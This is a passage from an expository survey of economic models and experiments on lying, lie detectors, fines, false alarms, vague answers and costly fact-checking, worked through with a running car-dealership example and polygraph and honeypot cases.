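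A more accurate detector can leave the receiver worse off, even with no false alarms. The abstract of Min and Ederer's 2022 version mentioned only cases in which the receiver gains or is unaffected; the December 2025 version adds that the receiver can lose. Their formulas also show the receiver's payoff dropping when the sender has no commitment and the parties play the equilibrium that is best for the sender. In that case, the payoff falls from 0.417 to 0.333 at a detection rate of 50%.

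The drop in the receiver's payoff depends on salespeople trying to get caught, which may not be realistic. If they kept saying "good" to buyers who ignored them, the payoff would stay at 0.333 up to 50% detection, with no loss at 25%. Salespeople in the model have a reason to try to get caught because a label is the only thing they can offer. On an actual lot, a salesperson with a good car and a sceptical customer would probably suggest having a mechanic look at the car.

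The policy of calling good cars "bad" at high detection rates is also fragile because salespeople have a reason to break it. Under that policy an honest "bad" always sells, while a false "good" may not, so every salesperson who has a bad car and is free to choose would say "bad". But in the example, buyers will buy the unflagged "bad" cars only if those include at most 40 of the 600 bad ones. The policy therefore has to bind for at least 93% of cars, whatever the detection rate. If it binds for fewer, the chain calls every car "good" instead, and the buyer does slightly better, with a payoff of 0.417 instead of 0.400 at a 75% detection rate. In general, Min and Ederer find that for a given detector, more commitment never helps the receiver and never hurts the sender.

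### Does the receiver know the policy?

Min and Ederer introduce their paper with the example of Donald Trump, who made more than 20,000 false or misleading claims as president. The rate rose as fact-checking and media attention increased, which fits the model. But Trump never published a rule for how often he would make false claims, and the rate could have risen for many other reasons.

Kamenica and Gentzkow list settings where commitment is more plausible. Under the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Brady v. Maryland*, prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Schools choose grading policies, and medical researchers must register a clinical trial before enrolling anyone if they want a major journal to consider it. In such cases the receiver can often find out the rule. However, few people would call a generous grade a lie, and nobody fact-checks it. The assumption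 of commitment seems most realistic where outright lying is least of a problem, and least realistic for politicians and witnesses.

Receivers may also doubt that the sender follows a published rule. *Ex-post Individually Rational Bayesian Persuasion* (2023) points out that adherence is hard to monitor, and that trust is especially difficult when the receiver can see that following the rule leaves the sender worse off. It therefore considers only policies that never require a message the sender likes less than disclosing nothing. This restriction doesn't help much on the car lot. A buyer with no information walks away, so an honest "bad" is no worse for the chain than silence. The policy therefore meets the restriction, even though the salesperson would still rather say "good".

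In the laboratory, experimenters can enforce the rule and show it to the receiver. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, ran a game that matches the running example without the detector. An urn held one red and two blue balls. The sender, who wanted the receiver to guess red, committed to a rule for reporting the drawn ball's colour. On average, senders hid about as much information as the theory predicts, though individuals varied widely.

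In the model, a buyer who is exactly 50% sure always buys. Fréchette and colleagues cite two other experiments, by Nguyen and by Au and Li, in which receivers who were 50% sure did what the sender wanted only about half the time. In their own experiment, the most profitable rule for senders, given how receivers behaved, was slightly more truthful than the predicted one. This matters for the flat part of the table because a sender who has to leave buyers somewhat more than 50% sure also has to leave them some gain.

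In a later version of the paper, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021) report results for rules that bound only some of the time. When senders could misreport freely, they revealed more in the announced rule than in the messages they chose after seeing the ball. Receivers paid more attention to the rule when it was more likely to bind. People therefore understood commitment fairly well, although some senders, whom the researchers call "commitment blind", behaved as if they had no commitment power.

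### Does the sender mind getting caught?

Samad and Rentschler, in *Bayesian Persuasion with Fact-Checking*, tested the effect of detection directly by using the same urn and adding a device that flagged false messages with a probability of 0, 25%, 50% or 75%. Sixty students took part at each rate and played 20 paid rounds, each staying a sender or receiver throughout. Receivers saw the sender's rule, the message and any flag. Receivers earned two dollars for each correct guess, and senders earned two dollars for each guess of "red".

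The theory predicts that lies about blue balls double as the detection rate rises from zero to 50%. Samad and Rentschler found no meaningful change in lying at any detection rate. Receivers responded to the evidence in the expected direction, so the detector helped them. The benefit can be large if senders don't adjust. For example, if the chain kept calling half of its bad cars "good", a 50% detector would raise the receiver's payoff from 0.333 to 0.417.

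Samad and Rentschler suggest that senders may dislike lying, may not have worked out the better strategy, or may not have expected receivers to reason as the theory assumes. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, which have different implications. A professional sales team might work out the strategy in time, but a dislike of lying could persist.

Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025), in *Why Don't People Lie More?*, found another reason senders hold back from lying. Senders in their experiments recorded true and false video messages about news events. When the task was to persuade, most told the truth even with an incentive to lie, because they wrongly expected the truth to be more believable. When persuasion wasn't the task, most followed the incentive and lied. This reason probably matters less for a typed message about a ball, where the sender's face and voice can't give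 a lie away.

Getting caught may also carry a penalty. Suppose the chain earns 1 on each sale and pays *P* for each flagged lie (again the reference's own calculation). By the honesty condition from the first section, calling a bad car "good" is profitable only if *q* is below 1/(1 + *P*). With *P* = 2, the cutoff is one-third. As *q* rises from zero towards one-third, the share of bad cars the chain lies about rises from 50% to 75%, and the buyer gains nothing. Just past one-third, the chain stops lying, and the buyer's payoff jumps from 0.333 to 0.5.

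*Strategic Disinformation Generation and Detection* (Yang, Yao and Zhou, 2025) finds a similar rise and fall in a model where the sender communicates after learning the state. When the detection rate is low, more accurate detection increases lying because it makes unflagged messages more persuasive. When the rate is high, more accurate detection deters lying. An experiment that compared only two detection rates could therefore find either effect.

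### What decides whether accuracy helps

The card player in the bluffing game also lies more as detection improves, but there the receiver gains from the start. Before the detector was introduced, the card player's statements carried no information, so the receiver learned something new from every flag. The chain, however, was already admitting to 100 bad cars, and the first 100 flags only replaced those admissions. Once the chain stops making admissions, the two cases match. At 75% detection, both the chain and the card player lie in 80% of their statements, and both receivers decide correctly 80% of the time. As the share of good cars approaches one-half, the threshold falls to zero and the flat stretch disappears.

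In Dziuda and Salas's market, better detection makes more dealers honest because a dealer whose lie is flagged can lose the price he would have gotten by telling the truth. The chain loses nothing by lying about a bad car, because the car wouldn't have sold with an honest label either.

Whether the buyer gains also depends on the kind of detector. When a state detector reveals nothing, the chain's labels become no more credible, so the chain has no more room to lie. Min and Ederer show that the chain then keeps the policy it would use with no detector, and the buyer gains at any detection rate. The buyer's payoff is 0.417 with a mechanic who fully examines a random half of the cars, but 0.333 with a lie detector that catches half of the chain's lies, the same as with no detector.

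## Small lies, vague answers and silence

The detectors described so far catch every lie with the same probability, but real checks rarely do. For example, a tax office is more likely to query a restaurant that reports no income than one that leaves out a tenth of its income. Senders who know which lies the detector tends to miss can choose those.

Take a dealer whose car has a quality score of 0 and who claims a score of *d*, somewhere between 0 and 1. The buyer believes any statement that the detector doesn't flag. An uncaught lie gains the dealer *d*. The detector catches it with probability *d*, and a caught lie costs *P*, with gain and cost both measured against telling the truth. On average the lie is worth

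(1 − *d*)*d* − *dP* = *d*(1 − *P* − *d*),

which is largest at *d* = (1 − *P*)/2. The best lie is therefore 0.5 without a penalty and 0.25 with a penalty of 0.5, and a penalty of 1 or more makes the dealer honest (the reference's own calculation, like the other worked examples in this section).

Suppose the detector instead catches half of all lies, whatever their size. A lie is then worth *d*/2 − *P*/2, which grows with *d*, so a dealer who lies at all claims a perfect score. At a penalty of 0.5, the dealer still gains from that lie on average. Averaged over all sizes of lie, the two detectors have the same catch rate, but the dealer exaggerates four times as much under the flat one. The size-sensitive detector is therefore more useful here, even though it catches only a quarter of the lies the dealer actually tells, while the flat one catches half. Its catch rate is lower because the dealer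 responds to it by telling smaller lies, which it usually misses.

The penalty needed to stop lying depends heavily on how well the detector catches very small lies. In the example above, a penalty of 1 is enough because the gain and the risk shrink in proportion as the lie gets smaller. If the detector instead catches a lie with probability *d*², the risk shrinks faster than the gain, and no finite penalty stops all small lies. The best lie is then 0.33 at a penalty of 1 and still about 0.06 at a penalty of 9.

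### When everyone exaggerates and buyers know it

The buyer in that example is naive. A buyer who knew that dealers add 0.25 would subtract it, and an honest dealer would then be underpaid. Kartik models communication when the receiver corrects for exaggeration in this way. Senders want to seem a higher type than they are, and lying reduces their payoff by an amount that rises more and more steeply with the size of the lie. If this loss comes from random checks that expose lies at a rate *q*, with a fine of *F* times the square of the lie's size, *d*, the expected fine is *qFd*².

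Kartik proves that there is no equilibrium in which higher types make higher claims and the receiver learns every type, however high the cost of lying. Each type would have to exaggerate to distinguish itself from the types below it, and near the top the sender runs out of higher claims to make. In the equilibria he focuses on, low types exaggerate by amounts the receiver can correct for, and high types all claim to be the highest type.

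Suppose all scores from 0 to 1 are equally common and the expected fine for exaggerating by *d* is 2*d*². With a naive buyer, dealers would again add 0.25. With a buyer who sees through them, a dealer whose car scores 0.4 claims 0.63, and the buyer correctly pays 0.40. An honest claim of 0.4 would fetch only 0.20, because dealers whose cars score 0.2 also claim 0.4. The exaggeration costs the dealer about 0.11 in expected fines, though it doesn't deceive the buyer. Dealers whose cars score above 0.60 all claim 1, and their cars sell for 0.80.

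Nearly every dealer lies in this market, yet the buyer learns the exact score of 60% of the cars. In the earlier market, with a flat 50% detector and no fines, the 40% of dealers with the worst cars claimed to have the best, and the buyer learned the exact score of only 20%. When fines grow with the size of the lie, more dealers lie, but their lies are smaller and predictable. In Kartik's model, claims approach the truth as the fines rise further. As the fines fall towards zero, high claims become so common that the buyer learns little from them.

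Kartik then lets the sender stay silent or make a vague but true statement, such as "between 0.3 and 0.6", with no greater penalty than for telling the exact truth. If the sender always wants to seem as high a type as possible, the same equilibria remain. The receiver takes silence to mean the lowest type and a range to mean its lowest point, so the sender gains nothing by being vague. That scepticism makes sense if the receiver is sure the sender knows the answer and no published policy has given vague answers a better meaning.

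### When the receiver writes the rules

In Kartik's model, the receiver can only react to what the sender says. In mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people with private information, the receiver first commits to a rule that sets a decision, and perhaps a payment, for each possible report.

Caragiannis, Elkind and colleagues (2012), in *Mechanism Design*, first considered rules under which some lies are impossible and the rest go undetected, and applied them to voting. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem states that with three or more possible winners, every voting rule either makes one voter a dictator or sometimes rewards a voter for lying about their preferences. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that the theorem still holds if voters can lie only by swapping two neighbouring candidates in their ranking, so preventing all larger lies is not enough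 to make voting honest.

They then let an agent tell any lie, but with a probability of getting caught that may depend on the truth, the claim or both. An agent who gets caught forfeits a payment and may also owe a fine. They characterised the decision rules that can be carried out with honest reports in this setting. They also proved that finding the cheapest scheme is computationally hard if the scheme may tolerate some lies.

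Even weak checks can deter lying if there is no limit on payments. Suppose each agent receives 10 unless a check catches them lying. An agent who could gain 1 by lying, with a 10% chance of losing the 10, then has no reason to lie. The payment must be at least the gain divided by the chance of getting caught. The *d*² detector causes trouble because this ratio grows without limit as lies get smaller.

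In Ball and Kattwinkel's *Probabilistic Verification in Mechanism Design* (2019), the receiver hears a claim and then picks a test, and the sender's true type determines the chance of passing it. Someone who claims to speak Finnish gets a Finnish test. Ball and Kattwinkel work out when each type has one test that is best at screening out all the others. If every type has such a test, the tests can be reduced to a single number for each pair of true and claimed types, which is the chance that the true type passes as the claimed one. They use these numbers to find the most profitable rules for the receiver. As the tests improve, the solution moves continuously from the outcome without verification to one in which the receiver captures all the gains from trade. Because the receiver commits to the rules, a slightly better test can't suddenly make the receiver worse off, as a slightly better detector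 did to the buyer on the car lot.

### Statements that no detector can flag

If the sender writes the policy, vague answers can make a detector useless. Min and Ederer add a message that is true in every state, such as "this car is good or bad". The dealership chain from the previous section can put this label on all 100 of its good cars and 100 of its 200 bad ones, and call the other 100 "bad". Half the vaguely labelled cars are good, so the buyer takes them. The chain sells 200 cars without lying, as many as it would sell if there were no detector. Without the vague label, a 75% detector would have raised the buyer's payoff from 0.333 to 0.400, but with it even a perfect detector wouldn't raise the payoff.

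Min and Ederer prove the same for any number of states above two, even if the sender must always name an exact state. Suppose a chain has 100 good cars, 100 poor ones and 100 wrecks. A buyer gains 1 from a good car, loses 1 on a poor one and loses 2 on a wreck. Without a detector, the chain does best by selling all the good and poor cars together, which leaves the buyer breaking even. It can get the same result with a detector by labelling every good or poor car "wreck" and every wreck "good". All 300 labels are false, so a flag adds nothing to what the buyer knows from the policy. A flag on "bad" proves that the car is good when there are only two states, but with three it leaves two possibilities.

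No business would publish that upside-down policy, but many leave some of their products ungraded. Silence can work as well if buyers are already inclined to buy. Suppose two-thirds of the cars are good and buyers need 50% confidence. If the chain has to label every car "good" or "bad", a detector that catches more than half of all lies reduces its sales, because checking makes even a label applied to every car informative. If the chain is allowed to leave cars unlabelled, it will label none of them and sell them all.

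The vague label works only if the salesperson commits to a rule for using it. Without that commitment, the salesperson would use it on all 200 bad cars, and buyers would then refuse to buy.

### Why honest people give checkable details

Police interviewers can exploit the fact that vagueness protects liars, even though they can't bind suspects to a policy. In the Verifiability Approach, a method from psychology, they look for details that someone could check. *Lie Detection* (Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof, 2022) cites accuracy of about 70% for this method, compared with about 54% for judgments based on demeanour. Liars want to include details because detailed accounts are more believable, but each detail is something the interviewer could disprove. Honest people don't usually face this dilemma. Telling interviewees how the method works improves its accuracy, because truth-tellers then add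 more checkable details than liars do. Telling them how demeanour is judged makes those judgments less accurate, because liars copy whatever honest people do.

Ioannidis and his co-authors analyse a game in which a suspect gives a precise or vague statement and a judge can pay to check it. Checks are more reliable for precise statements. A check is equally likely to be right about the innocent and the guilty, so a detection rate of 80% comes with a false-alarm rate of 20%. Innocent suspects are always precise, so the judge convicts anyone who is vague. Guilty suspects can invent details and hope for an acquittal, but they face an extra penalty if a check exposes them.

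For example, let half the suspects be guilty. A correct verdict is worth 1 to the judge, a wrong one is worth 0, and a check reduces the judge's payoff by 0.1. Acquittal is worth 1 to the suspect, an exposed liar loses a further *P*, and inventing details takes no effort. The judge gets *q* − 0.1 on average by checking a precise statement. Acquitting without a check gives the judge an average payoff equal to the share of innocent people among those who are precise. The judge is willing to check some precise statements and let others pass only if these two payoffs are equal. At a detection rate of *q* = 80%, the share of innocent people must then be 70%, so 43 of every 100 guilty suspects invent details, compared with 25 at a detection rate of 90%.

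The penalty doesn't appear in that calculation and affects only how often the judge checks. A guilty suspect is indifferent between inventing details and staying vague if the overall chance of exposure is 1/(1 + *P*), as in the honesty condition from the first section. At 80% detection, the judge has to check 62.5% of precise statements if *P* is 1, and only 31% if *P* is 3. A harsher penalty therefore lets the judge check less often, but guilty suspects lie just as often. Ioannidis and colleagues show that making lies harder to invent has the same effect. More reliable checks do reduce lying, because the judge is then willing to check even when fewer of the precise statements are false.

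The penalty still has to be high enough for checks to deter anyone. In the example, if *P* is below 0.25, all the guilty suspects invent details even when the judge checks every precise statement.

In the model, the judge immediately convicts anyone who makes a vague statement, including an innocent person who can only say "I was home alone, asleep." The authors assume that innocent people can always say something checkable, which is more plausible for a crime on a busy afternoon than for one at three in the morning.

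### "I don't know"

Claiming not to know is harder to punish than a false claim about the facts, and harder to recognise as a lie if some senders really are ignorant. Khalmetski, Rockenbach and Werner (2017), in *Evasive Lying in Strategic Communication*, tested whether a fine for lying leads people to claim ignorance instead. In Cologne, 282 participants played ten rounds as financial advisers or investors. Investment conditions were good or bad with equal probability, and the adviser learned the conditions 60% of the time. The adviser earned 11 points if the investor invested and 8 otherwise. The investor earned 12 points from investing in good conditions, 3 from investing in bad ones and 6 from abstaining.

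Advisers who didn't know the conditions automatically sent the message "I do not know". In half the groups, informed advisers could send it too. In some groups, advisers lost one point for a false "good" or "bad" if the investor went ahead, but never for a false "I do not know". The table shows what advisers chose to say about bad conditions.

| Message | Ignorance not available, no fine | Ignorance not available, fine | Ignorance available, no fine | Ignorance available, fine |
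|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" | 70.3% | 50.0% | 62.8% | 49.4% |
| "I do not know" | – | – | 11.4% | 26.7% |
| "Bad" (the truth) | 29.7% | 50.0% | 25.8% | 23.9% |

The fine raised truth-telling by 20 percentage points when advisers couldn't feign ignorance, but had no effect on truth-telling when they could, and feigned ignorance more than doubled. The fine was deliberately small, and a successful lie still paid more than the truth.

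About four in five of the advisers who feigned ignorance under the fine expected to earn more from a false "good", even allowing for the fine, so money doesn't explain their choice. Khalmetski and his co-authors conclude that feigning ignorance must weigh less on the conscience than a direct lie. Without that difference, nobody in their model would feign ignorance unless the fine were high enough to stop direct lies altogether.

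The fine still gave investors some protection. When advisers knew that conditions were bad and couldn't claim ignorance, investors went ahead about 63% of the time without a fine and 54% with one. When advisers could claim ignorance, the rates were 62% and 57% (all four rates are the reference's own calculations from the message and investment rates). Roughly half of the protection survived, because "I do not know" persuades fewer people than "good". The excuse also hurt advisers who truly didn't know. Investors went ahead after "I do not know" more than 70% of the time when it had to be honest, but only 39% of the time when it could be an excuse and lying carried a fine. An investor with an ignorant adviser would have gained 1.5 points on average by investing.

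In *Deceptive Communication*, Alempaki, Burdea and Read (2021) isolated senders' moral aversion to each kind of deception by giving each sender only one alternative to the truth. Across three experiments with 3,615 participants, that alternative was a direct lie, feigned ignorance, a partial truth or silence. Senders deceived more often with partial truths and silence than with direct lies, although they expected direct lies to work at least as well. The difference between feigned ignorance and direct lies was not clear. The gap between direct lies and evasions narrowed when senders knew that the receiver would later find out what they had done, so evasions appeal to senders partly because nobody can be sure they were evading. Receivers found direct lies the most convincing, followed by partial truths.

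### Lies that one outcome cannot disprove

Even exact claims differ in how easily events can contradict them. Tergiman and Villeval (2021), in *The Way People Lie in Markets*, studied this with a game played by students in Lyon. A project manager sees three cards, each with a 50% chance of having a star, and tells an investor how many stars there are. The manager earns 230 tokens if the investor invests and 30 if not. The computer then turns over one of the cards for both to see. An investor who invested earns 300 tokens if that card has a star and 30 if it is blank, while one who stayed out earns 100.

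If a manager announces three stars and a blank turns up, the investor knows the announcement was false. If the manager announces two, neither a star nor a blank can prove it false. The chance of exposure therefore depends on the claim as well as on the size of the lie. A manager with no stars can claim two without being exposed, whereas a manager with two stars who claims three has a one-in-three chance of exposure.

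The game lasted 27 rounds. In one version, with 84 participants, managers played with a randomly chosen investor each round. In the other, with 78, they played with the same investor throughout. The table shows how often managers who lied at least once told each kind of lie when their cards allowed it.

| Lie | Chance of exposure | Random partners | Same partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three stars claimed, none held | 100% | 27.9% | 1.4% |
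| Three stars claimed, one held | 67% | 30.7% | 2.5% |
| Three stars claimed, two held | 33% | 41.5% | 16.7% |
| One or two stars claimed, fewer held | 0% | 52.1% | 46.7% |

With a lasting partner, managers almost stopped telling the riskiest lies but told the deniable ones about as often as before. The share of liars who told only deniable lies, and were truthful when they held three stars, rose from 9% to 47%. In lasting pairs, these liars earned an average of 203 tokens a round, compared with 172 for the other liars.

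They had good reason to be careful, because in lasting pairs only 16% of investors invested in the round after an exposed lie, compared with 63% after a blank card that exposed nothing. With random partners, the difference was small and could have been due to chance.

Some of these lies might have been well meant, because investing pays on average even with a single star and many investors were too cautious to do it. But nearly two-thirds of the liars in lasting pairs also exaggerated when they held no stars, and investing was then certain to lose money.

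Deniable lies did show up in managers' records over many rounds. Managers with a lasting partner announced two or three stars 72% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had reported honestly. Investors could see the full list of past announcements on their screens, but Tergiman and Villeval found no clear sign that an improbably good record made them less willing to invest. Catching a manager in a lie did make them less willing.

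## False alarms

Most of the detectors discussed so far flag only lies, but real detectors also flag some true statements. This is true of a polygraph examiner testing an anxious but honest employee, and of a program that monitors a language model. False alarms hurt the receiver because a flag no longer proves that a statement is a lie, and because senders gain less from honesty when they may be punished anyway.

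### When most flags are wrong

Suppose a detector flags 90% of lies and 1% of true statements, and one statement in 1,000 is a lie. Out of 100,000 statements, 100 are lies, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 true statements. So only 90 of the 1,089 flagged statements, or about 8%, are lies. The worked figures in this section are this report's own calculations.

Catching every lie would barely help, because only 9% of flags would be right. For half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.09%. Most flags are wrong because lies are rare. If half of all statements were lies, 99% of the same detector's flags would be right.

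The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), an evidence review for the US government, gives an example of testing 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. The test in the example is more accurate than the evidence suggests the polygraph is. Polygraph examiners use heart rate and other bodily responses to infer whether someone is lying. In the example, the examiners can choose how suspicious a result must be before someone fails.

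| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Share of failures who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 0.5% |
| Strict | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 4.9% |

The strict test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but it passes eight of the ten spies. The National Research Council advised agencies that insisted on screening to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. Doctors can use screening tests with many false positives because they often have a more accurate second test, but no such test exists to check a failed polygraph.

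False alarms also make unflagged statements less believable, because they remove true statements from that group. In the running example of 300 cars, a detector that catches half of all lies leaves the buyer just willing to buy an unflagged car. If it also flags 10% of true statements, only 90 of the 190 unflagged cars (47%) are good, and the buyer is no longer willing to buy one. The detector would have to catch 55% of lies to make the buyer willing again.

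### When honesty gets punished

In the first section, a lie was worth (1 − *q*)*g* − *qP* on average, and the truth was worth zero. If every flag costs the sender *P*, whether or not the statement was false, the truth is worth −*rP*. Honesty then pays when

(*q* − *r*)*P* ≥ (1 − *q*)*g*.

With *g* = 1 and *P* = 9, a false-alarm rate of 5% raises the detection rate needed for honesty from 10% to 14.5%.

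Without false alarms, a penalty of 99 would have reduced the required detection rate to 1%. With them, the required rate is still about 6%, and no penalty can bring it down to 5%, because the detector would then flag truths as often as lies. Larger penalties also hurt honest people who are wrongly flagged. At *P* = 99, an honest sender loses 4.95 on average, almost five times the gain from a successful lie, so anyone free to stay silent would probably do so.

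Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, use a similar condition for theft. Their thief keeps the loot even when caught, so a fine *f* deters theft when (*q* − *r*)*f* exceeds *g*. If people care only about average outcomes, one more wrongful fine weakens deterrence exactly as much as one more missed thief. Wrongful fines weaken it more when people dislike risk, because losing *f* matters more to an innocent person, who has no loot, than saving *f* does to a thief, who has some.

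Wrongful convictions based on mistaken identity may not weaken deterrence, according to an argument by Lando that Rizzolli and Stanca cite. A person can be convicted of someone else's burglary whether or not they commit one themselves, so that risk gives them no reason to commit one. The argument doesn't apply to a detector that checks each statement, because a sender can avoid the risk of a false alarm by lying and risking detection instead.

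To test the theory, Rizzolli and Stanca gave students in Milan €10 and let them steal another €10 from an anonymous partner. The fine was also €10, and everyone knew the error rates. In the first study, 48 students made repeated choices under different error rates. In the second, 144 students made one choice each.

| Thieves who escape the fine | Honest people fined | Stole, first study | Stole, second study |
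|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 29% | – |
| 50% | none | 81% | 75% |
| none | 50% | 87% | 92% |
| 25% | 25% | 77% | – |

Stealing was worth €5 more than honesty, on average, in each of the last three rows. Wrongful fines led to more theft than missed thieves did, though in the first study the difference could easily have been due to chance. Rizzolli and Stanca then changed the starting money to see whether people particularly resented unjust punishment. This reversed the gap: 78% stole when they started with €20 and some fines were wrongful, while 94% stole when they started with nothing and half of thieves escaped. The reversal suggests that theft depended on how much the money was worth to people rather than on which kind of error the court made.

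The fine only equalled the amount stolen, so honesty never paid better than theft in this experiment, even with no errors. For that reason, the results show that both types of error increase theft, but not where a stronger penalty would stop it. The students made no statements, so a dislike of lying couldn't have affected their choices.

In *Judicial error and cooperation*, Markussen, Putterman and Tyran studied a game where people contribute to a common pot and an authority punishes those who don't. They found that punishing contributors did as much damage as failing to punish non-contributors. Given a choice, participants preferred an authority that missed non-contributors to one that punished contributors. An earlier version, *Judicial Error and Cooperation* (2014), reports that this preference was no stronger than expected from people maximising their income.

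### A seller with a policy

False alarms affect the dealership chain differently. Without them, the chain still sells 200 of its 300 cars when a detector catches 25% of lies. Min and Ederer prove in their Proposition 10 that, for any detection rate below the threshold described earlier (50% here), the buyer's payoff stays the same if the false-alarm rate is low enough. The chain's payoff, however, falls to

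µ(1 − *r*)/*t*,

where µ is the share of good cars and *t* the confidence that buyers need.

With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the chain sells 190 cars. The detector flags five of the 100 good cars, and buyers refuse them because most of the flagged cars that the chain calls good are bad. The chain can sell only one bad car for each of the other 95 good ones. It therefore loses ten sales to false alarms and none to the lies that the detector catches.

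As the false-alarm rate rises from zero to the detection rate, the chain's payoff must fall and then recover. By Proposition 9, whenever the false-alarm rate is between these two values, the chain earns less than it would with no detector. When the false-alarm rate equals the detection rate, the detector is useless and the chain is back to 200 sales.

Without a detector, the chain does best when each label leaves buyers either exactly 50% sure that the car is good or certain that it is bad. A detector that misses some lies and raises some false alarms splits the cars under each label into a flagged group and an unflagged group. If the label covers both good and bad cars, the two groups contain different shares of good ones, so buyers can't be exactly 50% sure about both groups. The chain then either loses the sale of some good cars or gives some buyers more confidence than they need.

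By the formulas in Min and Ederer's proof, with a detection rate of 25%, sales fall to about 182 as the false-alarm rate rises to 9%, then start to increase. Above 9%, the chain sells more by labeling every good car "bad". A flag on a "bad" label makes buyers more confident, so it can no longer stop a good car from selling. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the chain labels 100 good cars and 83 bad ones "bad", and all 183 sell.

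This also raises buyers' payoff from 0.333 to 0.361, because three-quarters of the flagged "bad" cars are good, a higher share than buyers need. A detector with the same detection rate and no false alarms would leave them worse off. But buyers gain only if the chain adopts upside-down labels and they understand them, which seems unlikely outside the model.

### When the sender wants to be disbelieved

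In *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu study a sender who always wants the receiver to guess wrong, as in the bluffing game. Their detector sometimes misses lies and sometimes flags truthful messages, and the two states need not be equally likely.

One application of the model is to honeypots, decoy computers that a network's defender sets up to attract intruders. Real machines are normally busy and decoys idle, but the defender can fake activity on a decoy or hide activity on a real machine. The attacker has a tool that detects 90% of these disguises but also raises a false alarm on 30% of undisguised machines. The attacker's payoff is 15 higher from attacking a real machine than from leaving it alone, and 22 higher from leaving a decoy alone than from attacking it. The equilibrium depends on how common decoys are.

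| Share of decoys | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Under 9% | makes all machines look busy, or all idle | attacks everything |
| 9–19% | makes all machines look busy | attacks everything |
| 19–67% | disguises some machines of each kind | trusts appearances if there is no flag, and usually distrusts them if there is |
| 67–83% | makes all machines look idle | attacks nothing |
| Over 83% | makes all machines look busy, or all idle | attacks nothing |

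In the second row, the attacker ignores a tool that catches 90% of disguises, for the same reason that most flags were wrong in the first example. Among 1,000 busy-looking machines, 100 of them decoys, the tool flags 90 decoys and 270 real machines, so attacking the flagged machines is still worthwhile.

In the middle row, the attacker uses the tool and the defender sometimes tells the truth. How often depends on which error is more common. If the receiver's stakes are equal in the two states, the share of true messages is

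*q*/(*q* + *r*) when false alarms are more common than misses, and

(1 − *q*)/(2 − *q* − *r*) when misses are more common.

With *r* = 0, the second formula gives the bluffing game's result that the sender lies more as detection improves.

Suppose one detector catches 90% of lies and flags 40% of truths, while another catches 60% of lies and flags 10% of truths. The gap between the two rates is 50 points for both detectors, but 69% of messages are true with the first and only 31% with the second. This sender tells the truth more often with the first detector because the sender wants true statements to be disbelieved, and false alarms cause this. The receiver gains nothing from the extra honesty and guesses correctly 69% of the time with either detector.

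A deceptive sender can also gain from a more accurate detector. When 10% of machines are decoys, an attacker with a poor detection tool attacks everything. If the tool still catches 90% of disguises but its false-alarm rate falls below about 15%, the attacker starts to act on its alarms and attacks less often. The defender loses a lot when a real machine is attacked, but little when an attacker recognises a decoy and leaves. The defender may therefore prefer an attacker who can sometimes detect the disguise. Pawlick and his co-authors conclude that defenders shouldn't always try to remove every sign of deception.

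### Where to set the threshold

Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a message is flagged. A lower threshold catches more lies but also flags more truths. The best threshold depends on how senders will react to it.

If senders won't react to the test at all, the receiver can weigh the two kinds of error by how common each is and how much harm it does. Counting errors alone would be a mistake when lies are rare. In the example of the ten spies, the sensitive test makes 1,600 errors and the strict one makes 47, but a test that everybody passes makes only ten, even though it misses every spy.

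If the aim is to deter, the best standard of proof doesn't depend on how common guilt is. Kaplow shows that this standard maximises *q* − *r*, the difference between the chances of correct and incorrect punishment. It punishes whenever the evidence is more likely if the person is guilty than if they are innocent. Kaplow distinguishes this from the legal rule of punishing when guilt is more likely than not. Demougin and Fluet (2004), in *Deterrence vs Judicial Error*, argue that this common-law rule may give people the best incentives, given the rules of evidence, even though it doesn't minimise errors. The two views are compatible if courts judge only the evidence about the case and ignore how common the offence is.

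The difference *q* − *r* is 64 percentage points for the sensitive polygraph test and 20 for the strict one. To satisfy the condition for honesty, the penalty must be at least 0.31 times the gain from lying under the sensitive test and 4.1 times under the strict one. But if the agency can set the penalty freely, loyal employees lose less in total under the strict test. The agency would punish 39 of them severely instead of 1,598 lightly, and the average loss per loyal employee would be about a third as large.

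When the sender wants the receiver to guess wrong, the receiver should make the two errors equally common. Pawlick and his co-authors found this numerically for detectors with the same *q* − *r*. A detector that catches 75% of lies and flags 25% of truths lets the receiver guess correctly 75% of the time, compared with 69% for the two detectors above. The sender exploits whichever error is more common, lying more when the detector misses too many lies and telling the truth more when it raises too many false alarms.

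The National Research Council thought polygraph screening might deter spies and prompt confessions if people believed it worked, even if the threshold were set so that few people failed. It also warned that officials who share that belief may relax other precautions.

If a threshold deters everyone from lying, every flag is a false alarm. A receiver who realises this has no reason to punish anybody, and senders who expect no punishment will start lying again. To keep everyone honest, the receiver must be bound to punish flagged senders even though they are almost certainly innocent.

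## Receivers and fact-checkers who decide when to check

In most of the models so far, the detector examines every statement for free. But mechanics charge for inspections, and fact-checkers can spend hours tracing a claim. The detection rate then depends on how often somebody decides that a check is worth the money or time. If everyone is honest, there is no point in paying for a check or punishing a sender it flags.

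Suppose a dealer says a car is "good", and the buyer can pay 0.1 to find out for certain whether that is true. A good car is worth 1 to the buyer and a bad one −1. The dealer gains 1 from a sale and pays a fine of 1 for a caught lie. Buyers wouldn't pay to check if no dealer lied, but every dealer with a bad car would lie if no buyer checked. So in equilibrium some dealers lie and some buyers check. A check costs 0.1 and saves the buyer 1 if the claim is a lie, so buyers are indifferent between checking a claim and trusting it only if exactly 10% of "good" claims are false. Dealers with bad cars are indifferent between lying and honesty only if buyers check half of all "good" claims. If the price of a check fell to 0.05, the share of "good" claims that are false would halve, but buyers would check just as often. This example, like the others in this section, is the reference's own calculation.

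### Paying to check a claim

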